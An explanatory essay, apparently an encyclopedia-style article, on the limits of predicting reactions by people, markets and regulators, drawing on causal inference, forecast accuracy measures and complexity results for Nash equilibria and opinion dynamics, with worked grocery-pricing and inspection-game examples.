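# Can an AI system predict how people, markets and officials will react to what it does? Complexity theorems and the empirical record

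## What predicting a reaction involves

A reaction is what people, firms, markets or officials do because of an action, compared with what they would have done without it. Anyone who sets a price, changes a tax or announces a policy has to guess at reactions, and retailers, airlines and hotels now use software for part of this. Several fields help explain how accurate these guesses can be. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Computational complexity, a branch of computer science, classifies problems by how much computation they require, and statistics provides ways to measure error.

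Writers disagree about how well an AI system could predict society's reactions to what it does. Some take theorems from complexity theory and game theory as proof that such predictions must fail, however capable the system. Others reply that the theorems concern worst cases and exact answers, and that only the record of actual forecasts can show what accuracy is achievable.

Arguments about social prediction often go wrong because they are unclear about exactly what is being forecast. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) complain in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* that advocates cite success on easy cases as evidence about hard ones. For example, forecasting a city's flu cases a few days ahead is much easier than forecasting a pandemic months ahead.

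Suppose an AI system sets prices for a grocery chain and is considering raising them all by 5%. It needs to estimate how many shoppers the chain will lose, whether its rival will match the increase, how its share price will move, and whether the competition authority will open an inquiry.

Parts of this already happen. Jacobs, in *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries*, describes an investigation in which 437 volunteers filled identical baskets on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, and found that prices for the same item differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said these were randomised tests that help its retail partners learn what matters to shoppers. Officials reacted too. Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it was ending its item-price experiments, but the New York Attorney General still wrote to demand more detail,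 according to Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that helped run the investigation. Kundu (2025), in *Instacart says it doesn't manipulate prices using AI*, relays a Reuters report that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, had sent a formal demand for information about the pricing tool. The FTC did not confirm an investigation.

### Four targets

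The grocery system could try to predict a single act, such as whether the rival will match the price rise within two weeks. It could give a probability for that act, say 70%, which would have to be checked over many similar forecasts because one outcome can hardly refute it. It could predict an aggregate, such as total sales next month. Or it could predict the effect of the rise, which is the difference between next month's sales with it and without it.

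The combined result of many people's decisions can be far easier to predict than each decision. Suppose the chain has 100,000 regular shoppers and each has a 4% chance of leaving. A forecaster who knows only this can't tell which shoppers will leave, but if they decide independently, there is a 95% chance that between about 3,880 and 4,120 of them will. The range is narrow because individual variations largely cancel out. This fails when something moves many shoppers at once, such as a newspaper story about the rise, and it doesn't correct the forecast if the 4% was wrong. It also doesn't help predict the rival or the competition authority, since there is only one of each. The share price combines many traders' decisions, but those decisions aren't independent because all the traders watch the same price.

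The difference an action makes is harder to check than any of the other targets. A passive forecast, meaning a forecast of an event that the forecaster does not influence, can be checked by waiting for the outcome. If the system forecasts sales of $98 million whatever the chain does, the accounts will show whether it was right. But checking the claim that the rise cost the chain $3 million also requires knowing whether sales would have been $101 million that month without the rise, which cannot be observed because the rise took place.

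Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A unit *u*, such as a shopper, a store or a whole chain, has two potential responses, Y(u, t) if it receives the treatment and Y(u, c) if it does not. The effect of the treatment on that unit is Y(u, t) − Y(u, c), and nobody can observe both terms.

Holland gives two ways around the problem, and both rest on untestable assumptions. One is to assume stability, as people do when they flick a light switch and presume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The grocery chain would assume that, without the price rise, this month's sales would have matched last month's, but a holiday or a heatwave can make this wrong. The other is to estimate the average effect across many units instead of the effect on one. The chain raises prices in randomly chosen stores, leaves the rest alone, and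 subtracts the mean sales of the unchanged stores from the mean sales of the others.

More ordinary data does not remove the difficulty. Machine-learning methods choose among models by how well each fits data held back for testing, but Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, points out that the effect an economist wants to estimate does not appear in any test set. Records of past prices can even be misleading. Hotel managers raise prices when demand is high, so prices and sales rise together. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* treats this pattern as a persistent obstacle in the industry. A model trained on such records will correctly forecast full hotels on expensive nights, but a manager who used it to set prices would wrongly conclude that raising them attracts guests.

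The hotel model makes a conditional forecast, which predicts what happens if a stated condition holds. Such a forecast is causal only if the condition is one that someone sets by acting, not one that the forecaster merely observes. When economists cannot run an experiment, they estimate the effect of price on sales using only price changes unrelated to demand, such as those that follow a change in the firm's input costs. Athey notes that the resulting causal model often predicts sales much worse than an ordinary regression does. Economists accept the worse predictions because they want to know what changing the price does to sales.

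Randomised tests work well for predicting how shoppers will react because there are so many shoppers. The grocery chain cannot divide competition authorities into a treatment group and a control group, and a rival that would respond to a chain-wide price rise may not respond to a trial in twenty stores. To predict how authorities and rivals will react, the system has to use theory or past cases that look similar.

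### Three limits

A forecaster can misjudge a reaction because it lacks information. For example, an AI system may have no data on a rival's costs or on a loyal customer's job loss that morning. Statisticians describe this limit by splitting a forecaster's error into a part that better methods could remove and a part that they could not. Missing information also limits prediction in chaotic systems, where small errors about the present grow exponentially, so detailed prediction fails after a limited time.

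An estimate can also fail because the calculation takes too long, even when the predictor has every relevant fact. Complexity theorems concern only this limit. They usually assume a complete description of the situation, and Roughgarden (2009) stresses in *Computing Equilibria* that the central difficulty arises even with just two players who both know all the payoffs.

The responders may also adapt. A rival that works out the chain's pricing rule can change its own, and traders who hear a forecast of the share price can trade on it. The theorems on this limit cover players who try to predict each other and performative prediction, in which a published forecast changes the outcome it is about. More data on past behaviour may help little, because the behaviour changes once the forecaster acts on the data.

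In practice these limits occur together, but a proof about one is not evidence about another. For example, a theorem that a calculation would take longer than the lifetime of the universe gives no reason to think that a rival's intentions are secret.

### P, NP, PSPACE and worst-case hardness

Roughgarden introduces the subject with two tasks. One is to match 1,000 medical graduates with 1,000 hospitals so that no graduate and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The other is to pick a committee of fifteen from 150 employees so that no two members dislike each other, or to show that no such committee exists. The matching problem has more possible answers than the universe has atoms, yet a known method solves it in a number of steps that grows only as the square of the number of graduates. Nobody has found a general method for the committee problem that is much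 faster than trying the combinations.

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The committee problem is in NP because checking fifteen names for quarrels is quick. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

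PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, since a program can try one candidate after another, reusing the same memory. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems, those at least as hard as everything in PSPACE, are harder than anything in NP. Long contests typically lead to such problems. An example is whether the chain has a price move such that, for every reply by the rival, the chain has a further move, and so on for a hundred rounds. The answer to that question seems to have no short, checkable proof.

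These results prove worst-case hardness, meaning that no fast method solves every instance of a problem if the standard conjectures hold. Typical instances may still be easy. If the grocery system must decide whether to raise the price of each of 30 products, it faces about a billion combinations, and each additional product doubles that number. A real supermarket sells far too many products for the system to try every combination, and a computer twice as fast could handle only one more product in the same time. But if each product's sales depend only on its own price, the system can avoid this difficulty by deciding on one product at a time.

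Roughgarden grants that the objection to worst-case analysis is legitimate. He recommends responding to it by stating exactly what structure the real cases have and proving that this structure makes them easy. He also warns against taking too much comfort from the objection, since NP-hard problems of even moderate size nearly always take a great deal of human and computing effort in practice.

### Nash equilibrium and PPAD

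Game theory's standard prediction is that strategic actors will play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The table below shows invented weekly profits in millions, with the grocery chain's profit first in each cell and the rival's second.

| | Rival holds | Rival raises 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain holds** | 10, 10 | 13, 8 |
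| **Chain raises 5%** | 8, 13 | 12, 12 |

Both firms would prefer to raise their prices together and earn 12 each instead of 10. But once both have raised, either one can increase its profit to 13 by going back to the old price. A firm that raises alone sees its profit drop from 10 to 8, so the only equilibrium is for both to keep the old price.

A forecast of how others will react is only as accurate as its assumptions about how they behave. *AI and collusion* (2026), from the Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator, describes pricing algorithms that follow a price leader and punish firms that deviate. If its rival matches every move, the chain is choosing between 10 and 12, so it raises its price. In a 2023 US lawsuit, according to a secondhand account in Chowhound's *Are Your Groceries Being Priced By AI?*, the FTC alleged that an Amazon tool known as Project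 Nessie picked out products whose prices Amazon could raise because competitors were likely to follow. If the allegation is right, Amazon predicted its rivals' reactions well enough to profit from them, and it could do so because the rivals followed rules.

Some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player picks each option a third of the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Because an equilibrium always exists, NP-hardness is the wrong measure of how hard it is to find one. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* explains that problems such as the committee problem are hard because they may have no solution.

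The class that fits is PPAD. Its defining problem is set in a network too large to draw, in which each point has at most one arrow leading in and at most one leading out. Starting from a point with an arrow out and none in, the path must stop somewhere, and the task is to find a point where a path stops. Following the arrows always works, but the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and is as hard as anything in it. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and so is finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function, which is a point the function barely moves. The case that PPAD contains hard problems is somewhat weaker than the case for NP, because PPAD could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ.

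*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* argues that if the fastest computers could not find an equilibrium, it is absurd to expect people to arrive at one. This is a reason to doubt the equilibrium as a forecast, but it is less clear whether it is a reason to doubt a forecaster who models behaviour directly. Roughgarden argues that if a program can efficiently imitate each person's decisions, it can also imitate a group's interactions, as long as neither the group nor the interaction is too large. This argument assumes a good model of each person, so the problem of missing information remains.

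### Measures of accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If competition authorities open inquiries after one price rise in ten, a system that always predicts a 10% chance of an inquiry is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes a risky price rise from a safe one.

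The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If 80% of such events happen, the average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, against 0.25 for a forecaster who always answers 0.5. The system that always answers "10%" scores 0.09, which is lower than 0.16 only because inquiries are rare, so a Brier score needs to be compared with another forecaster's score on the same events.

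For quantities such as sales, researchers more often report explained variance, or R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. Perfect prediction gives 1, and doing no better than guessing the average gives 0. A model can have excellent calibration but a low R². Martin and colleagues cite an earlier model of how widely Twitter posts spread. Its predictions were right on average almost everywhere along the scale, but it explained only about a third of the variance between individual posts.

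What remains may be irreducible error, the error that is left for the best possible predictor given the information available. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, set out the standard decomposition. Write X for what the forecaster knows about a case, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

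The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among cases that look identical to the forecaster, and no algorithm can reduce it. For example, two shoppers may have the same purchase history, but only one of them leaves. The second term is learning error, the gap between the prediction and the true average for cases of that kind. Better methods or more training examples can reduce it.

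The spread in the formula is "irreducible" only for a given X. Adding a record of which shoppers live next door to the rival's new store would distinguish shoppers who otherwise look alike, and so lower the spread. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, therefore reserve the term for randomness that no conceivable measurement would remove, and argue that nobody can tell when a forecaster has reached that limit. Lundberg and colleagues studied a contest in which hundreds of researchers used 12,942 survey variables, gathered from birth to age nine, to predict American children's school grades at fifteen. The best model reached an R² of 0.19. That result depends on the survey questions, the six-year gap and the methods of the time, so by Yan and Rahal's argument it doesn't establish how predictable school grades are.

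## The difficulty of computing what strategic actors will do

A game small enough to solve by hand shows what computing a Nash equilibrium involves.

### An inspection game

A firm can break a safety rule or comply with it, and a regulator can inspect or not. Breaking the rule gains the firm 2, but if the regulator inspects, the firm also pays a fine of 8, for a net loss of 6. Each inspection costs the regulator 1, and catching a violation is worth 5 to it. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

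| | Regulator inspects | Regulator stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm violates** | −6, 4 | 2, 0 |
| **Firm complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the firm always violates, the regulator will inspect, and a firm that expects an inspection will comply. The regulator then stops inspecting to save money, so the firm goes back to violating. For the outcome to be stable, both must randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options, because a player who strictly preferred one option would always choose it.

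Write p for the probability that the regulator inspects and q for the probability that the firm violates. Complying gives the firm 0, so it is indifferent when violating also gives 0 on average:

−6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 8p = 0, so p = 1/4.

Staying away gives the regulator 0, so it is indifferent when

4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1 = 0, so q = 1/5.

Each side's equilibrium rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so raising the fine can leave the violation rate unchanged. Suppose lawmakers double the fine to 16. The firm's equation becomes 2 − 16p = 0, so the regulator inspects half as often. The regulator's equation hasn't changed, so the firm still violates a fifth of the time. This forecast assumes that both sides play the equilibrium.

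A forecaster can remain uncertain even when a game is trivial to solve. Someone who knows this equilibrium can do no better than assign each possible violation a 20% probability.

### Larger games

When each player has two options, it is easy to see that both players must use both. In larger games, the hard part is finding which options each player uses. Roughgarden shows that once these are known for a two-player game, the remaining indifference conditions are linear, and a computer can solve them quickly. A program could therefore try every pair of subsets of options, one for each player, until it finds a pair whose equations have a solution.

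A player with 10 options has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty subsets of them, so for two such players there are about a million pairs of subsets to check. At a billion checks a second, this takes about a thousandth of a second. With 30 options each, there are about 10¹⁸ pairs, and checking them at the same speed takes more than 36 years.

The 1964 Lemke–Howson algorithm was meant to be faster in practice than trying everything. It moves from one candidate solution to a neighbouring one by swapping a single option at a time. But Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, notes that Savani and von Stengel constructed games in which the algorithm takes exponentially many steps.

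### Why the problem is probably not NP-complete

When decades of work have produced no fast method for solving a problem, computer scientists usually try to prove that it is NP-complete, meaning both in NP and NP-hard. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* reproduces Nimrod Megiddo's argument that this approach almost certainly cannot work for Nash equilibria.

In the committee problem, fifteen names prove that a compatible committee exists, but there seems to be no comparably short proof that none does. Suppose somebody found a fast way to translate any committee problem into a game, where any equilibrium would reveal whether a compatible committee exists. Nash's theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium in either case, and an equilibrium is short and easy to check, so it would serve as a short proof whenever no such committee exists. Every problem in NP would then have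 short proofs for its "no" answers, which complexity theorists consider almost as unlikely as P = NP.

### How PPAD captures the problem

Nash's proof that an equilibrium exists leads to the kind of path that defines the class PPAD, and the inspection game is small enough to show how. In a square with the inspection rate p running across and the violation rate q running up, each point is a pair of strategies. An arrow at each point shows how the players would like to change their strategies. The firm wants to violate more when p is below 1/4, so the arrows there point up, and less when p is above 1/4, so they point down. The regulator wants to inspect more when q is above 1/5, so the arrows there also point right, and less when q is below 1/5, so they also point left. The arrows circulate clockwise around (1/4, 1/5), the only point where neither player wants to change.

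We can find such a point without solving equations by dividing the square into tiny triangles and colouring each corner red, yellow or blue according to which of three ranges of directions its arrow falls in. If a triangle has all three colours, the arrows at its corners point in conflicting directions, so it must lie next to a point where the arrow nearly vanishes.

Each triangle can be pictured as a room, and each edge with one red end and one yellow end as a door. A room with corners of all three colours has exactly one door, and every other room has two or none. The colours along the outer edge can be arranged so that exactly one door leads in from outside. Anyone who enters there and always leaves a room by its other door can never return to an earlier room, because that room would need a third door. They can't get back outside either. There are finitely many rooms, so the walk must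 end in a room with one door, which is next to an approximate equilibrium.

This walk is short in a square, but a game between two players with 30 options each has 58 dimensions, and the number of rooms grows exponentially with the dimension. Each room is still easy to examine, so computing a Nash equilibrium is in PPAD.

The harder task is to show that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any other problem in PPAD. This requires the opposite translation, from an arbitrary network of paths to a game. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou did this by encoding the network as a continuous function on a cube, with approximate fixed points only where paths end, and then building a game that computes the function.

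This game uses the players' probabilities to do arithmetic. Each player chooses "stop" or "go", and the probability of "go" represents a number. To multiply X by Y, the construction uses a player *z*, whose probability Z will be the answer, and a helper *w*. The helper earns X·Y for stopping and Z for going, while *z* earns money for doing the opposite of *w*. If Z were larger than X·Y, the helper would go, so *z* would stop and Z would be 0, which can't be larger than X·Y. If Z were smaller than X·Y, the helper would stop, so *z* would go and Z would be 1, which can't be smaller than X·Y. So Z = X·Y in every equilibrium.

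Joining many such groups gives a game with many players. The last step replaces them with three "lawyers", each choosing for about a third of the players. This proves that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete with three players. A few months later, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng noticed that the construction multiplies only by constants and never needs the product of two players' probabilities. This let them reduce the number of players to two, which surprised researchers because two-player games are simpler in other respects. For example, a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium in rational numbers, while a three-player game with rational payoffs may have only irrational ones.

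Games built this way do not resemble a dispute between a firm and its regulator, and Roughgarden remarks that their elaborate structure seems unlikely to occur in real games. But the hardness doesn't depend on finely tuned payoffs. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) reports that Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed, under a slightly stronger assumption than usual, that no algorithm is reliably fast even after small random changes to the payoffs of a two-player game. The three acknowledge in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that this result does not imply that games and markets are hard to solve in practice.

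### Approximate equilibria

Real players may not bother to change strategy for a tiny gain, so a forecaster might settle for an approximate equilibrium. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching. To make ε comparable across games, theorists scale payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the problem easier when there are two players. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that a two-player game with n options per player always has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses only about (ln n)/ε² of them, so a program can ignore larger subsets. With ε = 0.1 and a million options, each player needs about 1,400. With a thousand options, each needs about 690, which hardly narrows the search.

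The resulting running time is quasi-polynomial, roughly n raised to the power log n for a fixed ε. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹ for an algorithm that takes n³ steps and about 10³⁰¹ for one that takes 2ⁿ. Roughgarden observes in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) that theorists who see a quasi-polynomial algorithm usually guess that a polynomial one exists too.

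Aviad Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) gave strong evidence against that guess. It proved that for some constant ε the quasi-polynomial time is essentially the best possible, assuming that the path-following problems that define PPAD take exponential time in the worst case. This assumption is stronger than assuming that PPAD contains hard problems.

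With many players, even approximating a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (Rubinstein, 2015) proves this for games in which each player has two options and interacts directly with at most three others, so the problem is hard even when individual choices are simple. However, the theorem proves hardness only for some constant ε, the most any player could gain by switching strategies, and that constant may be very small. For networks of two-player games like these, an algorithm by Argyrios Deligkas and colleagues finds approximate equilibria for any ε above 1/2. That is a very loose standard, since a player could be giving up half the range of payoffs.

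An approximate equilibrium can also be a poor forecast. Suppose the regulator inspects a quarter of the time and the firm never violates. The firm cannot gain by changing, and the regulator could gain only 0.25 by never inspecting, which is 5% of the range of its payoffs. If an approximate equilibrium allows gains of up to 5%, the violation rate can be anywhere from 0 to about 27%, although the exact equilibrium rate is 20%.

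### Games with several equilibria

A forecaster often needs to know which equilibrium will occur. Goldberg illustrates this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. They catch the stag only if both hunt it, and then each gets 8. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. In one equilibrium both hunt the stag, in another both hunt hares, and in a third each hunts the stag with probability 1/8. A forecaster who has found one of these equilibria still doesn't know what the hunters will do.

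Finding an equilibrium with a particular property is NP-hard, even with two players, because such an equilibrium may not exist. The property might be that both players earn at least a given amount, or that a certain player ever uses a certain option. The grocery chain would face this kind of problem if it wanted to know whether its rival cuts prices in any equilibrium.

Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved the result about payoffs, and Roughgarden gives a proof that turns the committee problem into a game. Two players each name an employee and choose to be "nice" or "mean". If both are nice, each earns 1 when they name two compatible people, slightly more when they name the same person, and nothing when they name two people who dislike each other. A mean player who names the same person as a nice player takes 15 from the nice player. To avoid this, nice players must spread their choices over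 at least fifteen employees. To keep their earnings above 1, they must also never name an incompatible pair. So the game has an equilibrium with earnings above 1 only if fifteen employees all get along.

Economists have proposed procedures for selecting one equilibrium. Many start from an altered game whose equilibrium is obvious, for instance because every player gets a large bonus for choosing their first option. They then gradually change the payoffs back to those of the real game and track the equilibrium as it moves. Tracking the equilibrium may require reversing the change for a while before going forward again, so the path can be very long.

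Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) that carrying out such path-following procedures is PSPACE-complete. Their result covers the best-known one, by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. The added difficulty comes from needing the end of one particular path. A computer can quickly check that a point is the end of some path, but the only obvious way to check that it is the end of the path from the chosen start is to follow that path. Players are unlikely to settle on an equilibrium by following such a procedure exactly, though they might reach the same one through habit or a shared convention.

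### Easier cases

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player looks for the strategy that guarantees the most against any opponent. John von Neumann's work in the 1920s made it possible to find these strategies in two-player games by linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear quantity subject to linear constraints and is fast even for large problems. But few of the reactions that matter to a grocery chain are zero-sum. The chain and its rival, for example, would both profit if they raised prices together.

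The number of players matters less when they are interchangeable. In anonymous games, such as drivers choosing between roads, each player cares how many others choose each option but not who they are. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* reports an efficient method for finding approximate equilibria of these games and notes that many markets and social interactions have this form.

Another option is to predict a correlated equilibrium, an idea that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. An imagined mediator draws a combination of actions at random from a probability distribution and privately tells each player their part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. A traffic light does something similar for two drivers at a crossroads.

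A correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium because its unknowns are the probabilities of whole combinations of actions, which makes every condition linear. Computing a Nash equilibrium requires multiplying one player's probabilities by another's. In the inspection game, let a be the probability of a violation with an inspection, b of a violation without one, c of compliance with an inspection, and d of compliance without one. The firm must be willing to violate when told to, so 2b ≥ 6a, and willing to comply when told to, so 6c ≥ 2d. The regulator's conditions are 4a ≥ c and d ≥ 4b.

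Together these give d ≥ 4b ≥ 12a ≥ 3c ≥ d, so all the terms must be equal. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, a = 1/20, b = 3/20, c = 4/20 and d = 12/20. These frequencies result when the regulator inspects a quarter of the time and the firm independently violates a fifth of the time.

Most games have more correlated equilibria than this one does, sometimes infinitely many, so computing one may not give a definite forecast. Correlated equilibria still have some appeal as predictions because simple learning rules reach them quickly. Roughgarden contrasts this with a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour, which shows that if players know only their own payoffs, no learning rule can guarantee that they reach a Nash equilibrium in less than exponential time in the number of players.

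### Acting first

An AI system that posts a price or announces a rule before anyone responds is what game theorists call a leader. It commits to a strategy, and the others, called followers, observe it and respond. The system therefore does not have to work out the equilibrium of a game in which everyone moves at once.

With one follower whose payoffs are known, the best commitment is easy to compute. For each of the follower's options, the leader finds its highest-payoff strategy that would make the follower choose that option. This is a linear program, because the leader's payoff and the follower's incentives are linear in the probabilities the leader assigns to its actions. If the follower has 30 options, the leader solves 30 linear programs and picks the best result.

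Committing first can change which strategy is best. In the inspection game, the regulator loses nothing from undetected violations, so if it could commit, it would inspect slightly less than a quarter of the time, let the firm violate constantly and gain from catching it. If every violation also did harm that lowered the regulator's payoff by 3, whether or not it inspected, the simultaneous equilibrium would stay the same and the regulator would lose 0.6 on average. If the regulator then publicly committed to inspecting slightly more than a quarter of the time, the firm would comply and the regulator would lose only about 0.25, all of it from inspecting.

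The calculation becomes harder when the leader does not know which of many types of follower it faces. It is still manageable if a regulator chooses only one inspection rate. Each type of firm complies once the rate passes some threshold, so 20 types give at most 21 cases to compare. But a regulator that divides inspectors among hundreds of sites can induce many more combinations of responses. If each type has two possible responses, 20 types can respond in up to about a million ways, each with its own linear program, and every additional type doubles that number.

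There is probably no general shortcut, because the leader's problem can also encode the committee problem. Suppose the leader divides its probability among the 150 employees. For each employee, there is a follower type that cooperates only if that employee gets at least 1/15. For each pair who dislike each other, there is a type that cooperates only if the two together get at most 1/15. At most fifteen of the single-employee types can cooperate at once, because the probabilities add up to 1. The leader can get fifteen of them and all the pair types to cooperate only if the fifteen employees are compatible, since two who dislike each other would together get 2/15. Finding the best commitment against many types is therefore NP-hard.

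A pricing system faces many types of shopper and sets many prices, so it could run into this problem. But the construction relies on followers whose conditions conflict intricately, and such conflicts are rare where shoppers respond to each product mostly separately.

### Jain's remark

The computer scientist Kamal Jain argued against equilibrium on the grounds that if your laptop can't find it, neither can the market. The theory of markets offers some support. In the standard model, developed by Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, traders bring goods and exchange them at common prices. Prices are in equilibrium if everyone can buy the best bundle they can afford and supply matches demand for every good. Computers can find such prices quickly in a version where buyers bring money and value each additional unit of a good the same. According to Goldberg, finding equilibrium prices in the Arrow–Debreu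 model becomes PPAD-complete when the value of additional units falls in steps, which is more realistic. Rubinstein showed that, in that case, even finding prices that approximately clear the market is PPAD-complete for some constant error.

Papadimitriou told Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, that the difficulty of computing equilibria "undermines the widespread use of Nash equilibrium" as the expected outcome of a game.

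The difficulty of finding an equilibrium is a reason to doubt that equilibrium describes behaviour. It doesn't show that behaviour is unpredictable, though it is sometimes taken to. Traders who cannot find an equilibrium still do something, such as copying last week's prices or matching a competitor. Roughgarden's argument about imitating individual decisions implies that a computer with a good model of each trader could reproduce what they do. The computer may be unable to find the equilibrium, but it doesn't need to if the market hasn't reached it.

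For example, suppose the regulator's budget covers inspections only a tenth of the time, and everyone knows it. Violating earns the firm 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 on average, so it always violates. This isn't an equilibrium of the original game, because the regulator would gain by inspecting more. Yet a forecaster who has read the budget can predict the firm's behaviour much better than one who has solved for the equilibrium.

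Defenders of equilibrium reply that nobody needs to compute it, because interaction will eventually lead players there. *The Complexity of Coordination*, an article in the Eastern Economic Journal, models simple actors who interact in parallel on a scale-free network, where a few members have very many connections and most have few. The actors converge to an equilibrium within a reasonable time, and the article concludes that computational complexity does not make Nash equilibrium less relevant in practice. The result shows that some decentralised systems settle quickly, which is compatible with equilibria being hard to compute in the worst case.

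In a congestion game, players choose among resources such as roads, and each resource gets slower as more players use it. If players keep switching to faster options one at a time, they always reach an equilibrium, but this can take exponentially many steps. Roughgarden reports that they quickly reach an approximate equilibrium if they all have the same options, delays don't rise too sharply with each added player, and players switch only to save a noticeable amount of time. If players have different options, this can again take exponentially many steps.

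*Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) examines whether any adjustment process could lead to equilibrium in all games. Earlier work proved that in one game with three options per player, no such process leads from every starting point to exactly the set of equilibria. That game depends on numerical coincidences that almost no other game has, and Biggar and colleagues prove that a suitable process exists for every game without them. The simplest such process moves the players straight towards one chosen equilibrium, slowing down near any others, so calculating even the first step requires knowing where that equilibrium is.

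Biggar and colleagues prove that, for three families of such processes, an efficient way to calculate each step would overturn widely held conjectures in complexity theory. They conjecture that the same is true of every such process. Even a process with easy steps might need exponentially many of them. These findings cast doubt on the claim that players always reach equilibrium eventually, but not on the weaker claim that they often reach it in games with helpful structure. The paper mentions known convergence results for zero-sum games and for two-player games in which one player has only two options, such as the inspection game.

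### Unknown payoffs and real people

All of these theorems assume that the forecaster has a complete and correct table of payoffs. In practice, a mistake in the table can matter more than the difficulty of the calculation, and a faster computer would not correct the mistake. If breaking the rule is worth 4 to the firm instead of 2, the regulator's equilibrium inspection rate doubles to 1/2. If catching a violation is worth 10 to the regulator instead of 5, the firm's violation rate falls from 1/5 to 1/10. An analyst who relies on equilibrium to forecast the firm's behavior therefore needs to know how much the regulator values catching a violation, which even the regulator may be unable to say.

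The theorems also don't measure how well anyone can forecast people. Even a perfect solver would return an equilibrium, and people may play differently. A forecaster with only the firm's record of violations, and without the payoff table, might still predict next year's violations quite well. The accuracy would depend on how regular the firm's behaviour is and whether it changes once the firm learns that someone is predicting it.

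## The difficulty of predicting crowds whose rules are known

Suppose nobody in a crowd acts strategically, and the forecaster knows who listens to whom and exactly how each person responds. The forecaster still has to calculate what the crowd will do, and computer scientists believe that some of these calculations are harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

### Majority-rule opinions

Suppose shoppers are deciding whether to boycott the grocery chain over its price rise. Each listens to certain others. Every evening they all reconsider at once, and those who disagree with more than half of the people they listen to change sides. Chistikov, Lisowski and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Opinion Diffusion is PSPACE-complete*, studied how hard it is to tell whether the opinions in such a process ever stop changing.

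Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev all listen to one another. Ann and Ben support a boycott, while Cara and Dev oppose it. Ann hears one person who agrees with her and two who don't, so she switches, and the other three switch at the same time for the same reason. The group is still split two against two, so the next evening everyone switches back, and the cycle repeats forever.

Suppose a fifth person, Eve, supports the boycott, and all five people listen to one another. Ann, Ben and Eve each hear two people on each side, so they keep their positions. Cara and Dev each hear three supporters and one opponent, so they switch. All five now agree, and nobody changes again. When everyone listens to everyone else, a group with an odd number of members always settles after one update.

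Some networks never settle but are still easy to predict. If three shoppers form a ring and each copies the opinion of the one before each day, a single pro-boycott opinion travels round the ring and returns every three days. Nine separate rings with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 members contain 100 shoppers in all, and if each ring starts with one supporter, the whole pattern repeats only every 223,092,870 days. A forecaster can work out everyone's opinion on any future day by dividing the number of days elapsed by the length of each ring and moving that ring's pro-boycott opinion forward by the remainder.

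Chistikov and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network settles from given starting opinions is PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no such shortcut for networks in general. Deciding whether any starting opinions would keep a network from settling is PSPACE-complete too.

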